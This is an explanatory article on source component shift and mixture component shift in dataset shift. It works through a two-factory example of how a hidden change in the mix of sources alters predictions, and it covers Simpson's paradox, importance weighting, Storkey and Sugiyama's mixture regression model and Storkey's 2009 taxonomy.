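# Source component shift and mixture component shift in the study of dataset shift and causal prediction

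## How a change in the mix of sources changes a prediction

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a predictor and the data it is later used on. It often arises because the data come from several sources, such as factories, hospitals or social groups, whose proportions later change. A hospital network might train a diagnostic model on records from city and village clinics and then open many more village clinics. The model can then predict poorly even if diseases and treatments stay the same at every clinic. The machine learning researcher Amos Storkey named this source component shift in a 2009 taxonomy. He used the name mixture component shift for the case in which each data point comes from a single source that nobody recorded.

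When the proportions of hidden sources change, the observed relation between a cause and its effect can change, or even reverse sign, while every causal process stays the same. This is a problem for the common advice to predict an outcome from its causes, which is based on the idea that causal relations hold up better than mere correlations when circumstances change.

### Joint and conditional distributions

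Suppose a buyer of machine parts records two things about each part: whether it runs hot (x=1) or cool (x=0), and whether it fails within a year (y=1) or survives (y=0). Here x is the covariate, the input to a prediction, and y is the outcome. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of each of the four combinations. The conditional distribution P(y|x) gives the probability of failure among parts of a given temperature, and this is what a predictor of failure has to learn. Any joint distribution splits in two ways:

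P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Both ways of splitting the joint distribution are mathematically correct, and the choice between them matters only when the population changes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, so P(altitude) differs between them. But altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both, so P(temperature|altitude) should be similar and carry over from one country to the other. In the opposite split, neither P(temperature) nor P(altitude|temperature) carries over.

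It would be convenient if one of the two splits always had a stable piece. With a hidden source, possibly neither does.

### Two factories

Suppose the buyer's parts come from two factories, A and B, which make the same part to different standards. In factory A, 80% of parts run hot; cool parts fail with probability 0.1 and hot parts with probability 0.2. In factory B, 20% of parts run hot; cool parts fail with probability 0.6 and hot parts with probability 0.9. Hot parts fail more often than cool ones in both factories, and B's parts fail much more often than A's at either temperature.

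The parts carry no factory stamp, so the buyer sees a mixture, that is, a weighted average of the two factories' distributions:

P(x,y) = P(A) P(x,y|A) + P(B) P(x,y|B)

The weights P(A) and P(B) are the factories' shares of the supply. The easiest way to see their effect is to count the failures in an order of 1,000 parts.

| Supply | Cool parts that fail | Hot parts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares:** 500 from A | 10 of 100 | 80 of 400 |
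| 500 from B | 240 of 400 | 90 of 100 |
| Pooled | 250 of 500 (0.50) | 170 of 500 (0.34) |
| **10% and 90%:** 100 from A | 2 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| 900 from B | 432 of 720 | 162 of 180 |
| Pooled | 434 of 740 (0.59) | 178 of 260 (0.68) |

With equal shares, a hot part looks safer than a cool one, 0.34 against 0.50, although heat raises the failure rate in each factory. The same figures come out of a formula that shows where the trouble lies:

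P(y|x) = P(A|x) P(y|x,A) + P(B|x) P(y|x,B)

This average weights A and B by their shares of the parts at a given temperature, which differ from their shares of the whole supply. Of the 500 cool parts, 400 come from B, so the prediction for a cool part is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50. Of the 500 hot parts, 400 come from A, so the prediction for a hot part is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. In the pooled data, temperature both affects the part and indicates which source it probably came from. The difference in sources outweighs the effect of temperature here, so the prediction is lower for hot parts than for cool ones.

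If the buyer shifts the order so that A supplies 10% of the parts and B 90%, B makes 97% of the cool parts and 69% of the hot ones. Temperature is then a weaker clue to which factory made a part, so the predictions reflect the harm that heat does, and their order reverses. The predicted chance of failure is now about 0.59 for cool parts and 0.68 for hot ones, even though the temperatures of the parts and their chances of failure have not changed within either factory.

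A predictor fitted to the earlier supply would expect about 458 failures in the new order of 1,000, but 612 would occur. An engineer who relied on it to choose parts for critical jobs would pick the hot ones, which are more likely to fail. With these failure rates, heat looks protective whenever A's share is between about 18% and 93%, so the misleading pattern is not specific to the 50–50 split. A buyer who could read a factory stamp on each part could avoid these errors by using the four rates 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, which stay correct under any mix.

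Every part of both splits, P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y), changes between the first supply and the second. P(x=1) falls from 0.50 to 0.26, and P(y=1) rises from 0.42 to 0.61. Both values of P(y=1|x) change, as the table shows, and the share of hot parts among the failures, P(x=1|y=1), drops from 0.40 to 0.29. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that when an unobserved variable influences both the covariates and the outcome, a change in its distribution can change all of these quantities. The distribution within each source s, P(x,y|s), stays fixed, but the buyer cannot observe s.

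### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call the reversal in the first supply Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in a whole population disappears or reverses in every subpopulation. Karl Pearson and colleagues reported such associations in 1899, as did Udny Yule in 1903. The paradox is named after Edward Simpson, who discussed a medical example in 1951. In his figures, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered, but the treated patients had a higher recovery rate among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%).

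Von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, compared a large Chinese study from February 2020 with Italian figures from 9 March. In every age group, a smaller fraction of confirmed cases had died in Italy than in China, but the fraction across all ages was higher in Italy. Each country's overall rate is an average of its age-group rates, weighted by each group's share of cases. Italy's overall rate was higher because most of its cases were people aged 60 or older, who die of Covid-19 far more often, while most Chinese cases were people between 30 and 59.

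The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) sets out two conditions needed for a reversal that apply to the factories. One is that the subpopulation must be associated with the covariate. If half the parts ran hot in A and half in B, temperature would not indicate which factory a part came from, and hot parts would have the higher predicted risk under every mix. The predictions would still change with the mix. Equal shares would give 0.35 for cool parts and 0.55 for hot ones, and a supply with 90% from B would give 0.55 and 0.83. The shift can therefore occur without the paradox, and a predictor can have the right sign and still be badly wrong about the risk.

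The other condition for a reversal is that the ranges of the hot and cool failure rates overlap. A pooled rate is an average of the factories' rates, so it always lies within their range. Cool parts fail at 0.1 or 0.6 depending on the factory, and hot parts at 0.2 or 0.9. These ranges overlap, so some mix can put the pooled cool rate above the pooled hot rate. If B's cool parts failed at 0.15, every hot rate would exceed every cool rate and no mix could produce a reversal.

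The arithmetic is simple, but *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) argues that the result feels paradoxical because people read the percentages as claims about what an action would do. Nobody believes that a drug could harm men and harm women yet help people in general. Pearl proves that this belief is correct for actions that don't change the relative sizes of the subpopulations. If such an action makes an event more likely in every subpopulation, it also makes the event more likely overall. Heating a part does not change which factory it came from, so if heating makes parts from each factory less safe, it cannot make parts safer overall. The same reasoning does not apply to seeing that a part is hot, because that changes the probability that it came from a particular factory.

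### The causal graph behind the numbers

A causal graph makes the difference between seeing and doing precise. It is a diagram in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. The factory example has three arrows: from source to temperature, from source to failure, and from temperature to failure. Pearl treats such a diagram as a blueprint for generating data step by step. First draw a factory according to the shares. Then draw the part's temperature, using that factory's rate of hot parts, and finally draw failure or survival, using the rate for that factory and temperature. Written out, the recipe is a product of three factors:

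P(s,x,y) = P(s) P(x|s) P(y|x,s)

A mechanism is a factor that sets a variable given its direct causes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen trace every change in a distribution to a change in at least one mechanism, and they conjecture that small changes usually involve only a few. They count P(s) as a mechanism, although s has no causes in the graph. The move from equal shares to 10% and 90% fits the conjecture well, because it changes P(s) and leaves the other two factors alone. But once the buyer averages over s, the unrecorded factory, the change in P(s) affects everything that the buyer still observes.

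The source in this graph is a confounder, a common cause of the covariate and the outcome. It is a hidden confounder if nobody has recorded it. Confounding is what separates observing x from setting it. An intervention, written do(x), forces a variable to a value from outside and so cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait. One gene causes the trait. The other merely shares a cause with it. Either is useful for predicting the trait in an undisturbed organism, but only knocking out the first would alter it. In the notation of the factories, the two quantities are:

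P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,s) P(s|x)

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,s) P(s)

The sums run over the sources and differ only in their weights. Observing a temperature changes the probabilities of the factories from P(s) to P(s|x), while setting the temperature leaves them at P(s). The weights in the second formula are the shares P(s), so even the average effect of an intervention depends on the mix of sources.

Data alone cannot determine the causal graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a graph in which the third variable is a confounder can generate exactly the same data as one in which it lies on the path from cause to effect. Choosing between them requires knowledge of the world. In the Covid-19 study, von Kügelgen and colleagues draw an arrow from country to age group because the country where a case occurs affects how old the patient is likely to be. Age is therefore part of how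 country affects the death rate. In the factory example, a part's temperature does not determine which factory made it, so the factory is not on the path from temperature to the outcome.

The term "environment" is also easy to confuse with "source". In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) consider data collected under several conditions, which they call environments. The observations in each environment are independent draws from that environment's own distribution of covariates and outcome. For the buyer, last year's supply could be one environment and this year's another. Both contain parts from A and B in some proportion, so the year of purchase does not identify the factory. The two labels would coincide only if each year's supply came from a single factory.

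### A new gauge and a redesigned part

A change in measurement can also upset the buyer's predictions. Suppose factory A installs a thermometer with a different scale, and half of its hot parts now get the label "cool". Of 500 parts from A, the label now covers 100 that are cool, of which 10 fail, and 200 that are hot, of which 40 fail. The failure rate among A's parts labeled "cool" rises from 0.10 to 0.17, although the parts themselves are no worse. Only the way x records temperature has changed, so recalibrating the thermometer fixes the problem.

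Or suppose factory B redesigns the part with a seal that cracks in the cold, so that its cool parts fail with probability 0.95 instead of 0.6. Heat now physically protects parts from failure in B. The mechanism P(y|x,s) has changed for one source, so reweighting the old records from A and B cannot give the new rate. Estimating it requires failure data from the redesigned parts.

A buyer can distinguish these cases from a change in the mix by checking the records within a single factory. When the shares change, the records within A and within B look the same as before, and the old rates give correct predictions again once the buyer learns the new proportions. A new gauge or a new seal changes the records within a factory. A buyer without factory stamps cannot make this check. If a single supplier changed its design and its running temperatures so that 26% of parts ran hot, with failure rates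 of 0.59 for cool parts and 0.68 for hot ones, the buyer would see the same pooled table that the 10% and 90% supply produces.

The Covid-19 data identified the subpopulations, which were age groups, so von Kügelgen and colleagues could separate the two kinds of change. To measure the effect of age, they calculated how China's overall fatality rate would change if its cases had Italy's ages while the rate in each age group stayed the same. This is the same calculation as changing the factories' shares. To measure the rest, they kept the Chinese age mix and substituted the Italian rates. At first this substitution lowered the overall fatality rate, but from mid-March it raised it. The reversal came at about the time of reports that hospitals in parts of Italy were collapsing. The timing does not prove that the hospitals were responsible, and differences in testing affected which infections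 became confirmed cases. But a change in patients' ages could not have caused the reversal, because the comparison held the age mix fixed.

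## Hidden sources enter the study of covariate shift, 2000 to 2007

In the early 2000s, the usual assumption in machine learning implied that the buyer's predicted failure rates should not change when the share of hot parts in the supply falls from 50% to 26%. Researchers assumed that P(y|x) was the same in training and in use, let P(x) differ, and asked how best to fit a predictor. In 2006 Storkey and the machine learning researcher Masashi Sugiyama proposed a different account, in which the covariates change because the mix of hidden sources has changed.

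### Weighting the training points

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). One of his examples was a sample survey whose respondents have different covariates from the population as a whole. His method gives each training point the weight

w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x)

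and fits the predictor to the weighted data. Here "test" refers to the data on which the predictor will be used. A training point counts for more if points like it are common in the test data. The weights work because P_train(x) × w(x) = P_test(x), so the average weighted error on the training data estimates the average error on the test data. This is known as importance weighting. Survey statisticians already used such weights, and Shimodaira later said that they were not his main contribution.

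With plenty of data, the weights matter only if the model class, the set of functions the fitting procedure can choose from, does not contain the true function. Takafumi Kanamori and Shimodaira give an example in Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the collection in which Storkey's taxonomy appeared. The true curve is y = −x + x³ plus noise, and the model is a straight line. The training values of x have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The curve falls near zero and climbs steeply further to the right, where many of the training points lie. With unlimited data, the best line for the training distribution has slope 0.5, while the best line for the test distribution has slope −0.73. An unweighted fit therefore slopes the wrong way for the test distribution, and weighting corrects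 this. In a simulation with 100 training points, the weighted line came close to a line fitted to 100 new points from the test distribution. Fitting a cubic would not require the weights, because the same cubic is correct everywhere and points from any region help to estimate it.

Weighting also makes the fit less stable, because it gives many of the points almost no weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 100 weighted points in this example are equivalent to about 42 equally weighted ones. Shimodaira therefore proposed raising w(x) to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). He chose λ with an information criterion, a formula that estimates the error on test data, which gave 0.56 in the example. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, chose λ by holding out parts of the training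 data and measuring the error on them, applying importance weights to those errors too. They fitted a straight line to a curve and tested it in a region with few training points. The average test error was 0.077 with their method and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation.

Storkey argued in the 2009 collection that even if a flexible enough model makes weighting unnecessary, weighting has a computational benefit, because a simple model can be fitted to only the region that matters. Sugiyama pointed out in the same book that a model can also be too flexible for the available data. Choosing the right flexibility means comparing models, many of them wrong, and an unweighted comparison is biased.

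Later theory supports both views, depending on whether the model is correct. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a broad class of problems in which the model is correct, no method has a better worst-case error rate than the unweighted fit. It also proves that weighting is optimal for certain worst cases in which the model is wrong. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that flexible models can be misspecified too. The choice of λ was still a research topic in August 2026, when *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) criticized selecting a single value because this ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is best.

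Importance weighting would not help the buyer of machine parts, because it corrects for a change in P(x), and here P(y|x) has changed as well. Weighting the old records to match the new supply would give each hot part a weight of 0.26/0.50 = 0.52 and each cool part a weight of 1.48. All parts of the same temperature get the same weight, so the predicted failure rate at each temperature does not change, and the buyer still expects too few failures.

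### Three kinds of change

In *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, written for the 2006 NIPS machine learning conference and published in 2007, Storkey and Sugiyama distinguished three cases. They used r for the hidden variable called s in the factory example.

| Name in the 2006 paper | What stays fixed | What changes | Storkey's name in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent covariate shift | P(y\|x) | P(x) | Simple covariate shift |
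| Dependent prior probability change | P(x\|y) | P(y) | Prior probability shift |
| Latent prior probability change | P(x,y\|r) for every r | P(r) | Mixture component shift |

The 2006 paper calls all three cases "covariate shift", but Storkey's 2009 chapter uses that term only for the first. He was already thinking about the wider problem in 2006, when he gave a workshop talk, *When Training and Test Distributions are Different* (2007), with nearly the same title as the chapter.

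The correct predictions after the fall in hot parts depend on the kind of shift. If the shift is independent, the predictions should stay at 0.50 for cool parts and 0.34 for hot ones. If the shift is latent, and the buyer knows that 80% of A's parts and 20% of B's run hot, then a supply with 26% hot parts must contain 10% from A, and the correct predictions are 0.59 for cool parts and 0.68 for hot ones. The buyer can rule out a dependent prior probability change here, because hot parts made up 40% of the failures and 57% of the survivors in the old supply, and no combination of the two could contain only 26% hot parts. But the buyer cannot tell from the temperatures alone whether the shift is independent or latent. New covariates can therefore improve the predictions without new outcomes only if the buyer has assumed the right kind of change.

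Storkey and Sugiyama suggest that the latent case arguably covers most situations. Formally, it includes the other two, since taking r to be x gives the first case and taking r to be y gives the second. But the definition is so general that we can conclude little from it about a real problem until we specify what r is, or at least what the distributions P(x,y|r) look like. Later work on worst-case training kept the definition, but Storkey and Sugiyama used it to build a model they could fit to data.

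### A model with two sets of sources

The model divides the sources into two sets. Sources in set 1 may occur in both the training and the test data, and they all share one regression, P₁(y|x). Sources in set 2 occur only in the training data and share another regression, P₂(y|x). Each source produces its own cluster of covariates, usually a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. With P₁ₜ(x) for cluster t of set 1 and P₂ₜ(x) for cluster t of set 2, the covariates have the distributions

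P_train(x) = β₁ Σₜ γ₁ₜ P₁ₜ(x) + β₂ Σₜ γ₂ₜ P₂ₜ(x)

P_test(x) = Σₜ γ′₁ₜ P₁ₜ(x)

β₁ and β₂ are the shares of the two sets in the training data. The γs are the shares of the clusters within each set, and the γ′s are their shares in the test data. All of these shares, and the positions and widths of the clusters, are unknown at the start. Since every test point comes from set 1, the prediction for a test point is P₁(y|x).

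This is narrower than latent prior probability change. It covers a buyer who stops ordering from factory B, because A can then be set 1 and B set 2, but not the move to 10% from A and 90% from B. In that move, both factories stay in the supply and have different failure rates at each temperature, so a single regression cannot describe them as separate sources.

Storkey and Sugiyama fit the model by expectation maximization, a procedure that alternates between guessing which source produced each point and re-estimating the sources from those guesses. The guess is a probability called a responsibility. For a training point (x,y), the responsibility of cluster t in set s is

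αₛₜ = βₛ γₛₜ Pₛₜ(x) Pₛ(y|x) / (the sum of the same product over all clusters in both sets)

A cluster gets a high responsibility for a point if it is common, often produces covariates like the point's, and has a regression that predicts the point's outcome well. For a test point, whose outcome is unknown, the formula uses only the covariates and the clusters in set 1.

The second step treats the responsibilities as fractional memberships. Each cluster's new center and spread are averages over the training and test points, weighted by the cluster's responsibility for each point. The new shares are average responsibilities. Each regression is a least-squares fit to the training points, weighted by the responsibility of the regression's set for each point. The two steps then repeat. The test covariates help to locate the clusters of set 1, which in turn helps to separate the two regressions.

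A buyer who drops factory B can see what the responsibilities do. In the old supply with equal shares, A made 80% of the hot parts. But A's responsibility for a hot part that failed is

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.47

and its responsibility for a hot part that survived is 0.97. There were 170 hot parts that failed and 330 that survived, so A is responsible for 80 failures and 320 survivors. The weighted failure rate is 0.20, which is A's true rate for hot parts.

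This calculation uses the factories' true rates, which the model would have to learn. Two factories have seven unknown numbers: one share, two rates of hot parts and four failure rates. The buyer's records give only four numbers, three from the old table of temperatures and failures and one from the share of hot parts in the new supply, so many pairs of factories would fit the records equally well. With continuous covariates, the assumed shapes of the clusters and regressions can provide the missing information, but the answer then depends on how accurate those shapes are.

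### Importance weighting as a special case

The model reproduces importance-weighted least squares under three assumptions: the training and test densities are known, set 1 has a single cluster, and both regressions have the same very large noise. The single cluster must then be P_test(x) itself, and A's role in the factory example passes to it. Its responsibility for a training point is

α = β₁ P_test(x) P₁(y|x) / [β₁ P_test(x) P₁(y|x) + β₂ P₂(x) P₂(y|x)]

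where P₂(x) is the covariate distribution of set 2. If the noise is large enough, any outcome is about equally likely under the two regressions. P₁(y|x) and P₂(y|x) then cancel, and the denominator becomes β₁ P_test(x) + β₂ P₂(x), which is P_train(x). This leaves

α ≈ β₁ P_test(x) / P_train(x)

The factor β₁ multiplies every weight equally, so it does not affect the fit, and the remaining factor is Shimodaira's weight. The weights no longer depend on the regressions, so one fit is enough.

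In this model, importance weighting amounts to ignoring the outcome when judging where a training point came from. The buyer who drops factory B would give every hot part the weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, whether it failed or survived, and would still predict a failure rate of 0.34 instead of 0.20. The derivation's assumption of large noise is needed when the training data contain a second source with a different regression. If P(y|x) is the same in training and test data, the weights are justified without it.

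Both approaches make a strong assumption when they treat the densities as known. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) removed this assumption from importance weighting by choosing weights that make the training covariates resemble the test covariates, without estimating any densities. Storkey and Sugiyama instead estimate the densities and the regressions together.

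### Tests on synthetic data and cars

Storkey and Sugiyama generated 100 datasets with one covariate and two linear regressions, each with one to three clusters. Each dataset had 200 training points and 200 test points, and the proportions of the clusters differed between the two sets. They compared their model with importance weighting and with two versions of mixture regression, which fits several regressions to data from unlabeled groups. One version ignored the shift. The other fitted its regressions without the test data, then chose the one whose clusters best matched the test covariates. The table gives mean squared errors for the synthetic data and standardized mean squared errors for a second test on cars.

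| Method | Synthetic data | Cars, origin 2 | Cars, origin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storkey and Sugiyama's model | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.568 |
| Importance weighting | 0.799 | 0.700 | 0.691 |
| Mixture regression, ignoring the shift | 0.881 | 0.740 | 0.706 |
| Mixture regression, choosing a regression afterwards | 2.864 | 1.224 | 1.386 |
| Single Gaussian process | not tested | 1.192 | 0.898 |

On the synthetic data, their model's average error was 24% lower than that of importance weighting, and it did better on 77 of the 100 datasets. It beat the method that chose a regression afterwards on only 72, even though that method's average error was more than four times as high. That method probably often chose well but made very large errors when it picked the wrong regression.

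These datasets came from the kind of process that the model assumes, and Storkey and Sugiyama acknowledge that good results on them cannot show whether the assumptions suit real problems. The fitting procedure can also stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere, so they ran every method from eight random starting points. They chose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The standard justification for BIC does not hold for mixtures, and Storkey calls it a heuristic in his 2009 chapter, which extends the model to Gaussian processes (a flexible form of regression). The number of clusters made little difference on the synthetic data, where the model's error stayed between 0.54 and 0.62 with one to five clusters.

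In a more realistic test, they predicted the fuel consumption of cars from four continuous attributes. They trained on cars from one place of origin and tested on cars from two others, using Gaussian processes for the regressions. Their model again had the lowest errors, 14% and 18% below those of importance weighting. In their figures, the method that chose a regression afterwards did worse than a single Gaussian process on both groups of cars, although they write that all the covariate shift methods did better.

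The car test does not show that a changing mix of sources caused the shift. The training data contained no cars from either test origin, so the sources in the model cannot simply be the places of origin. The model can be right only if hidden types of car occur across origins and each type has the same relation between attributes and fuel consumption in every origin. The lower errors are consistent with this, but Storkey and Sugiyama did not identify such types or check that this relation was the same across origins.

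## The 2009 taxonomy and its three forms of source component shift

The 2006 model described one arrangement of hidden sources and one way their mix could change. Storkey's *When Training and Test Sets Are Different*, the opening chapter of the 2009 collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues (the online manuscript is dated 2013), gives a wider list of reasons why a predictor's training data may differ from the data it is later used on. The chapter begins with two examples: a camera company that wants to sell its recognition software for other cameras, and a country that wants to copy another's measure against underage drinking. Whether either plan will work depends on what differs between the old setting and the new one, so Storkey classifies shifts by how they arise.

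### Six kinds of dataset shift

Each kind has its own causal graph. In the table, v indicates whether a data point is in the training set, and x₀ is an underlying quantity available to the predictor only through a measurement x = f(x₀).

| Kind of shift | Causal graph | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | x → y | P(x) | P(y\|x) |
| Prior probability shift | y → x | P(y) | P(x\|y) |
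| Sample selection bias | x → y, x → v, y → v | The training set has only points with v=1; the test set has no such filter | P(x,y) in the whole population |
| Imbalanced data | As above, but only y affects v | The share of each class, by design | P(x\|y) |
| Domain shift | x₀ → y, x₀ → x | The measurement f | P(y\|x₀) |
| Source component shift | s → x, s → y, x → y | How much each source contributes | The character of each source |

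Storkey's example of simple covariate shift is predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits. In spam filtering, whether a message is spam affects the words in it, so a change in the share of spam is a prior probability shift.

Timing cars at a fixed point on a motorway to estimate drivers' average speed introduces sample selection bias, because fast cars pass the point more often than slow ones. Imbalanced data is a deliberate version of this bias. A lender predicting defaults might keep every record of a default but only a tenth of the records of borrowers who repaid. A model trained on these records overstates the odds of default tenfold, so a predicted probability of 0.50 should be 0.09. The lender can make this correction because it chose the sampling rates and therefore knows them.

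Examples of domain shift are the effect of inflation on prices and the effect of lighting on the colors in a photograph. For source component shift, Storkey mentions products from several factories and the traffic on a university's network, which varies through the year as different groups of students come and go. He thinks source component shift might be the most common kind of dataset shift, but he supports this only with examples.

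The categories overlap. If the chance of selection depends on x but not on y, sample selection bias becomes simple covariate shift. If it depends only on y, P(x|y) is the same in the selected data and the population, as in prior probability shift. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) uses this to model both shifts together, giving each point a sampling weight with one factor for the covariates and another for the outcome. A change in the mix of sources can also be simple covariate shift. If factories A and B had the same failure rate at each temperature, a change in their shares would alter only the number of hot parts.

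Mixture component shift is a form of source component shift. For prediction, the important distinction is between a change in how the covariates arise or are recorded and a change in the proportions of the sources. Simple covariate shift and domain shift are both changes of the first kind, but they too need different remedies. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The covariate distributions differ between the hospitals, so the investigators try importance weighting, but it hardly helps because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The remedy for this domain shift is calibration, as it is for factory A's new thermometer. Calibration would not help a buyer whose mix of suppliers has changed.

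Storkey's definition of domain shift doesn't cover changes in how people record the outcome, which are common in medicine. Butler and colleagues point out that the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria changed which patients counted as having sepsis, from those with signs of inflammation to those with failing organs. Here P(y|x₀) changes although the patients may be the same, and none of the six categories quite fits.

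### When a conditional model is safe

A conditional model describes P(y|x) but not P(x). Most regression and classification methods work this way. A conditional model can predict well whatever the causal direction, as long as the distribution stays the same. Storkey argues that once the distribution shifts, such a model is safe only if its form matches the causal process, meaning that the data are generated by drawing x and then drawing y given x. Accurate predictions before the shift are not evidence that the model meets this condition.

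Suppose a word occurs in 80% of spam messages and 10% of other messages. If half of all messages are spam, a message with the word is spam with probability 0.89. If the share of spam drops to 20%, that probability drops to 0.67, even though the word is still as common in spam and in other messages as before. A filter that learned P(y|x) directly now overestimates the probability of spam. A filter that learned P(x|y) needs only the new share of spam, which it can estimate from how often the word now occurs. If 24% of new messages contain the word, the share of spam must be 20%, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

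Later writers have shortened Storkey's condition. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) attributes to him the advice that models for covariate shift are appropriate if the features can be considered causes of the labels. This is not enough in the factory example, where heat causes failures in both factories but P(y|x) still changes with the supply. A conditional model is safe only if whatever changes affects the outcome through x alone, and the choice of factory also affects the outcome through the quality of the part.

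Storkey's own smoking example has the same weakness. He acknowledges in a footnote that there may be confounders and sets them aside for illustration. Butler and colleagues also use smoking and lung cancer, but they include age, occupational hazards and socioeconomic status as confounders. Suppose people in hazardous jobs smoke more and also get lung cancer more often for other reasons. If many of these jobs disappear, the risk among smokers will fall even if smoking is as harmful as ever. A predictor that uses only smoking habits is then subject to a source component shift, with occupation as the source.

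In the next chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, the philosopher David Corfield makes a more careful claim about causal predictors. He writes that if the inputs include the outcome's direct causes, we can more readily expect a classifier to keep working when the distributions of the *other* variables change. The factory example is consistent with this, because the source is itself a direct cause of failure. A buyer who records only temperature has left out the direct cause that changes.

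### Mixture component shift

Mixture component shift is the form seen in the factory example, where each part comes from one unrecorded factory and only the proportions P(s) change:

P(x,y) = Σₛ P(s) P(x,y|s)

Storkey describes it as a natural extension of prior probability shift, with the proportions of a hidden variable changing instead of those of the outcome. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2020) gives it the same causal graph as the factory example.

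The sources need not all contribute at the same time. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) applies the term "source component shift" to data from several environments, each with its own distribution, where the environment directly affects both the input and the outcome. When the data moves from one environment to another, the first source's share falls from 100% to zero, which is an extreme change in proportions.

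Matsuno (2025), in *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach*, requires every source to have a positive share at some point during training, and suggests that if a source first appears after training, the change may not count as source component shift. This requirement rules out some cases that look like changes in proportions. In one example from Galstyan and colleagues, the training set contains red 4s but no red 9s, while the test set includes a red 9. If we treat each combination of digit and color as a source, the shares of the sources have changed, but the share of red 9s in training is zero, so reweighting the training data cannot produce one. Galstyan and colleagues treat the problem as a separate kind of shift, in which the digit causes the image and the link between digit and color changes.

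### Factor component shift

In factor component shift, several influences act on every data point, and their strengths change:

P(x,y) = (1/Z) exp(Σₖ aₖ Φₖ(x,y))

Each function Φₖ describes the form of one influence and stays fixed. The strength of that influence is aₖ, and Z scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Unlike a mixture, which adds the distributions of its sources, this formula multiplies the effects of its factors.

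For an example, suppose that all parts come from a single factory, and that vibration tends to make parts both run hot and fail. Let Φ₁ be 1 for a hot part that fails and 0 for any other part, with strength a₁ = 1. Good steel makes failure less likely at any temperature, so let Φ₂ be 1 for every part that fails, with strength a₂ = −1. The formula then gives these weights, before division by Z:

| | Survives | Fails |
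|---|---|---|
| Cool part | 1 | e⁻¹ = 0.37 |
| Hot part, normal vibration (a₁ = 1) | 1 | e⁰ = 1 |
| Hot part, strong vibration (a₁ = 2) | 1 | e¹ = 2.72 |

Under normal vibration, 59% of parts run hot, and the failure rate is 0.27 for cool parts and 0.50 for hot ones. When the vibration doubles in strength, 73% run hot and the failure rate for hot parts rises to 0.73. The share of hot parts among the failures also rises, from 0.73 to 0.88, so both P(y|x) and P(x|y) change. Every part is subject to both influences, so there is no separate group of "vibration parts" whose share has grown, and no method could sort the parts by source.

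The type of shift also depends on which factor's strength changes. A change in the quality of the steel alters a₂, which multiplies the joint distribution by a function of y alone. P(x|y) stays the same, so this is a prior probability shift. Similarly, a change in the strength of a factor that involves only x is a simple covariate shift. The new category is needed for factors like vibration that link the covariates and the outcome.

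### Mixing component shift

Mixing component shift has the same sources as mixture component shift, but each recorded outcome is an average over many of them. Storkey appeals to the central limit theorem, by which an average of many independent quantities is approximately Gaussian, and so gives the outcome a Gaussian distribution:

P(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) exp(−½ (y − μ(x))ᵀ C(x)⁻¹ (y − μ(x)))

μ(x) = Σₛ P(s|x) μₛ(x)

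C(x) = Σₛ P(s|x) Cₛ(x)

Here μₛ(x) and Cₛ(x) are the mean and covariance of the outcome in source s. (The printed chapter leaves out the factor −½.) The weights P(s|x) depend on the proportions P(s), so a change in the proportions moves the mean.

Suppose the buyer packs hot parts into crates of 100 and records only the number of failures in each crate. With equal supplies from the two factories, a typical crate holds 80 parts from A and 20 from B, and 34 of them fail. When A supplies 10% and B 90%, a typical crate holds 31 parts from A and 69 from B, and 68 fail. The average failure rates are the same as for single parts. But every crate contains parts from both factories, whereas a single part comes from only one, so the counts cluster around one value instead of two.

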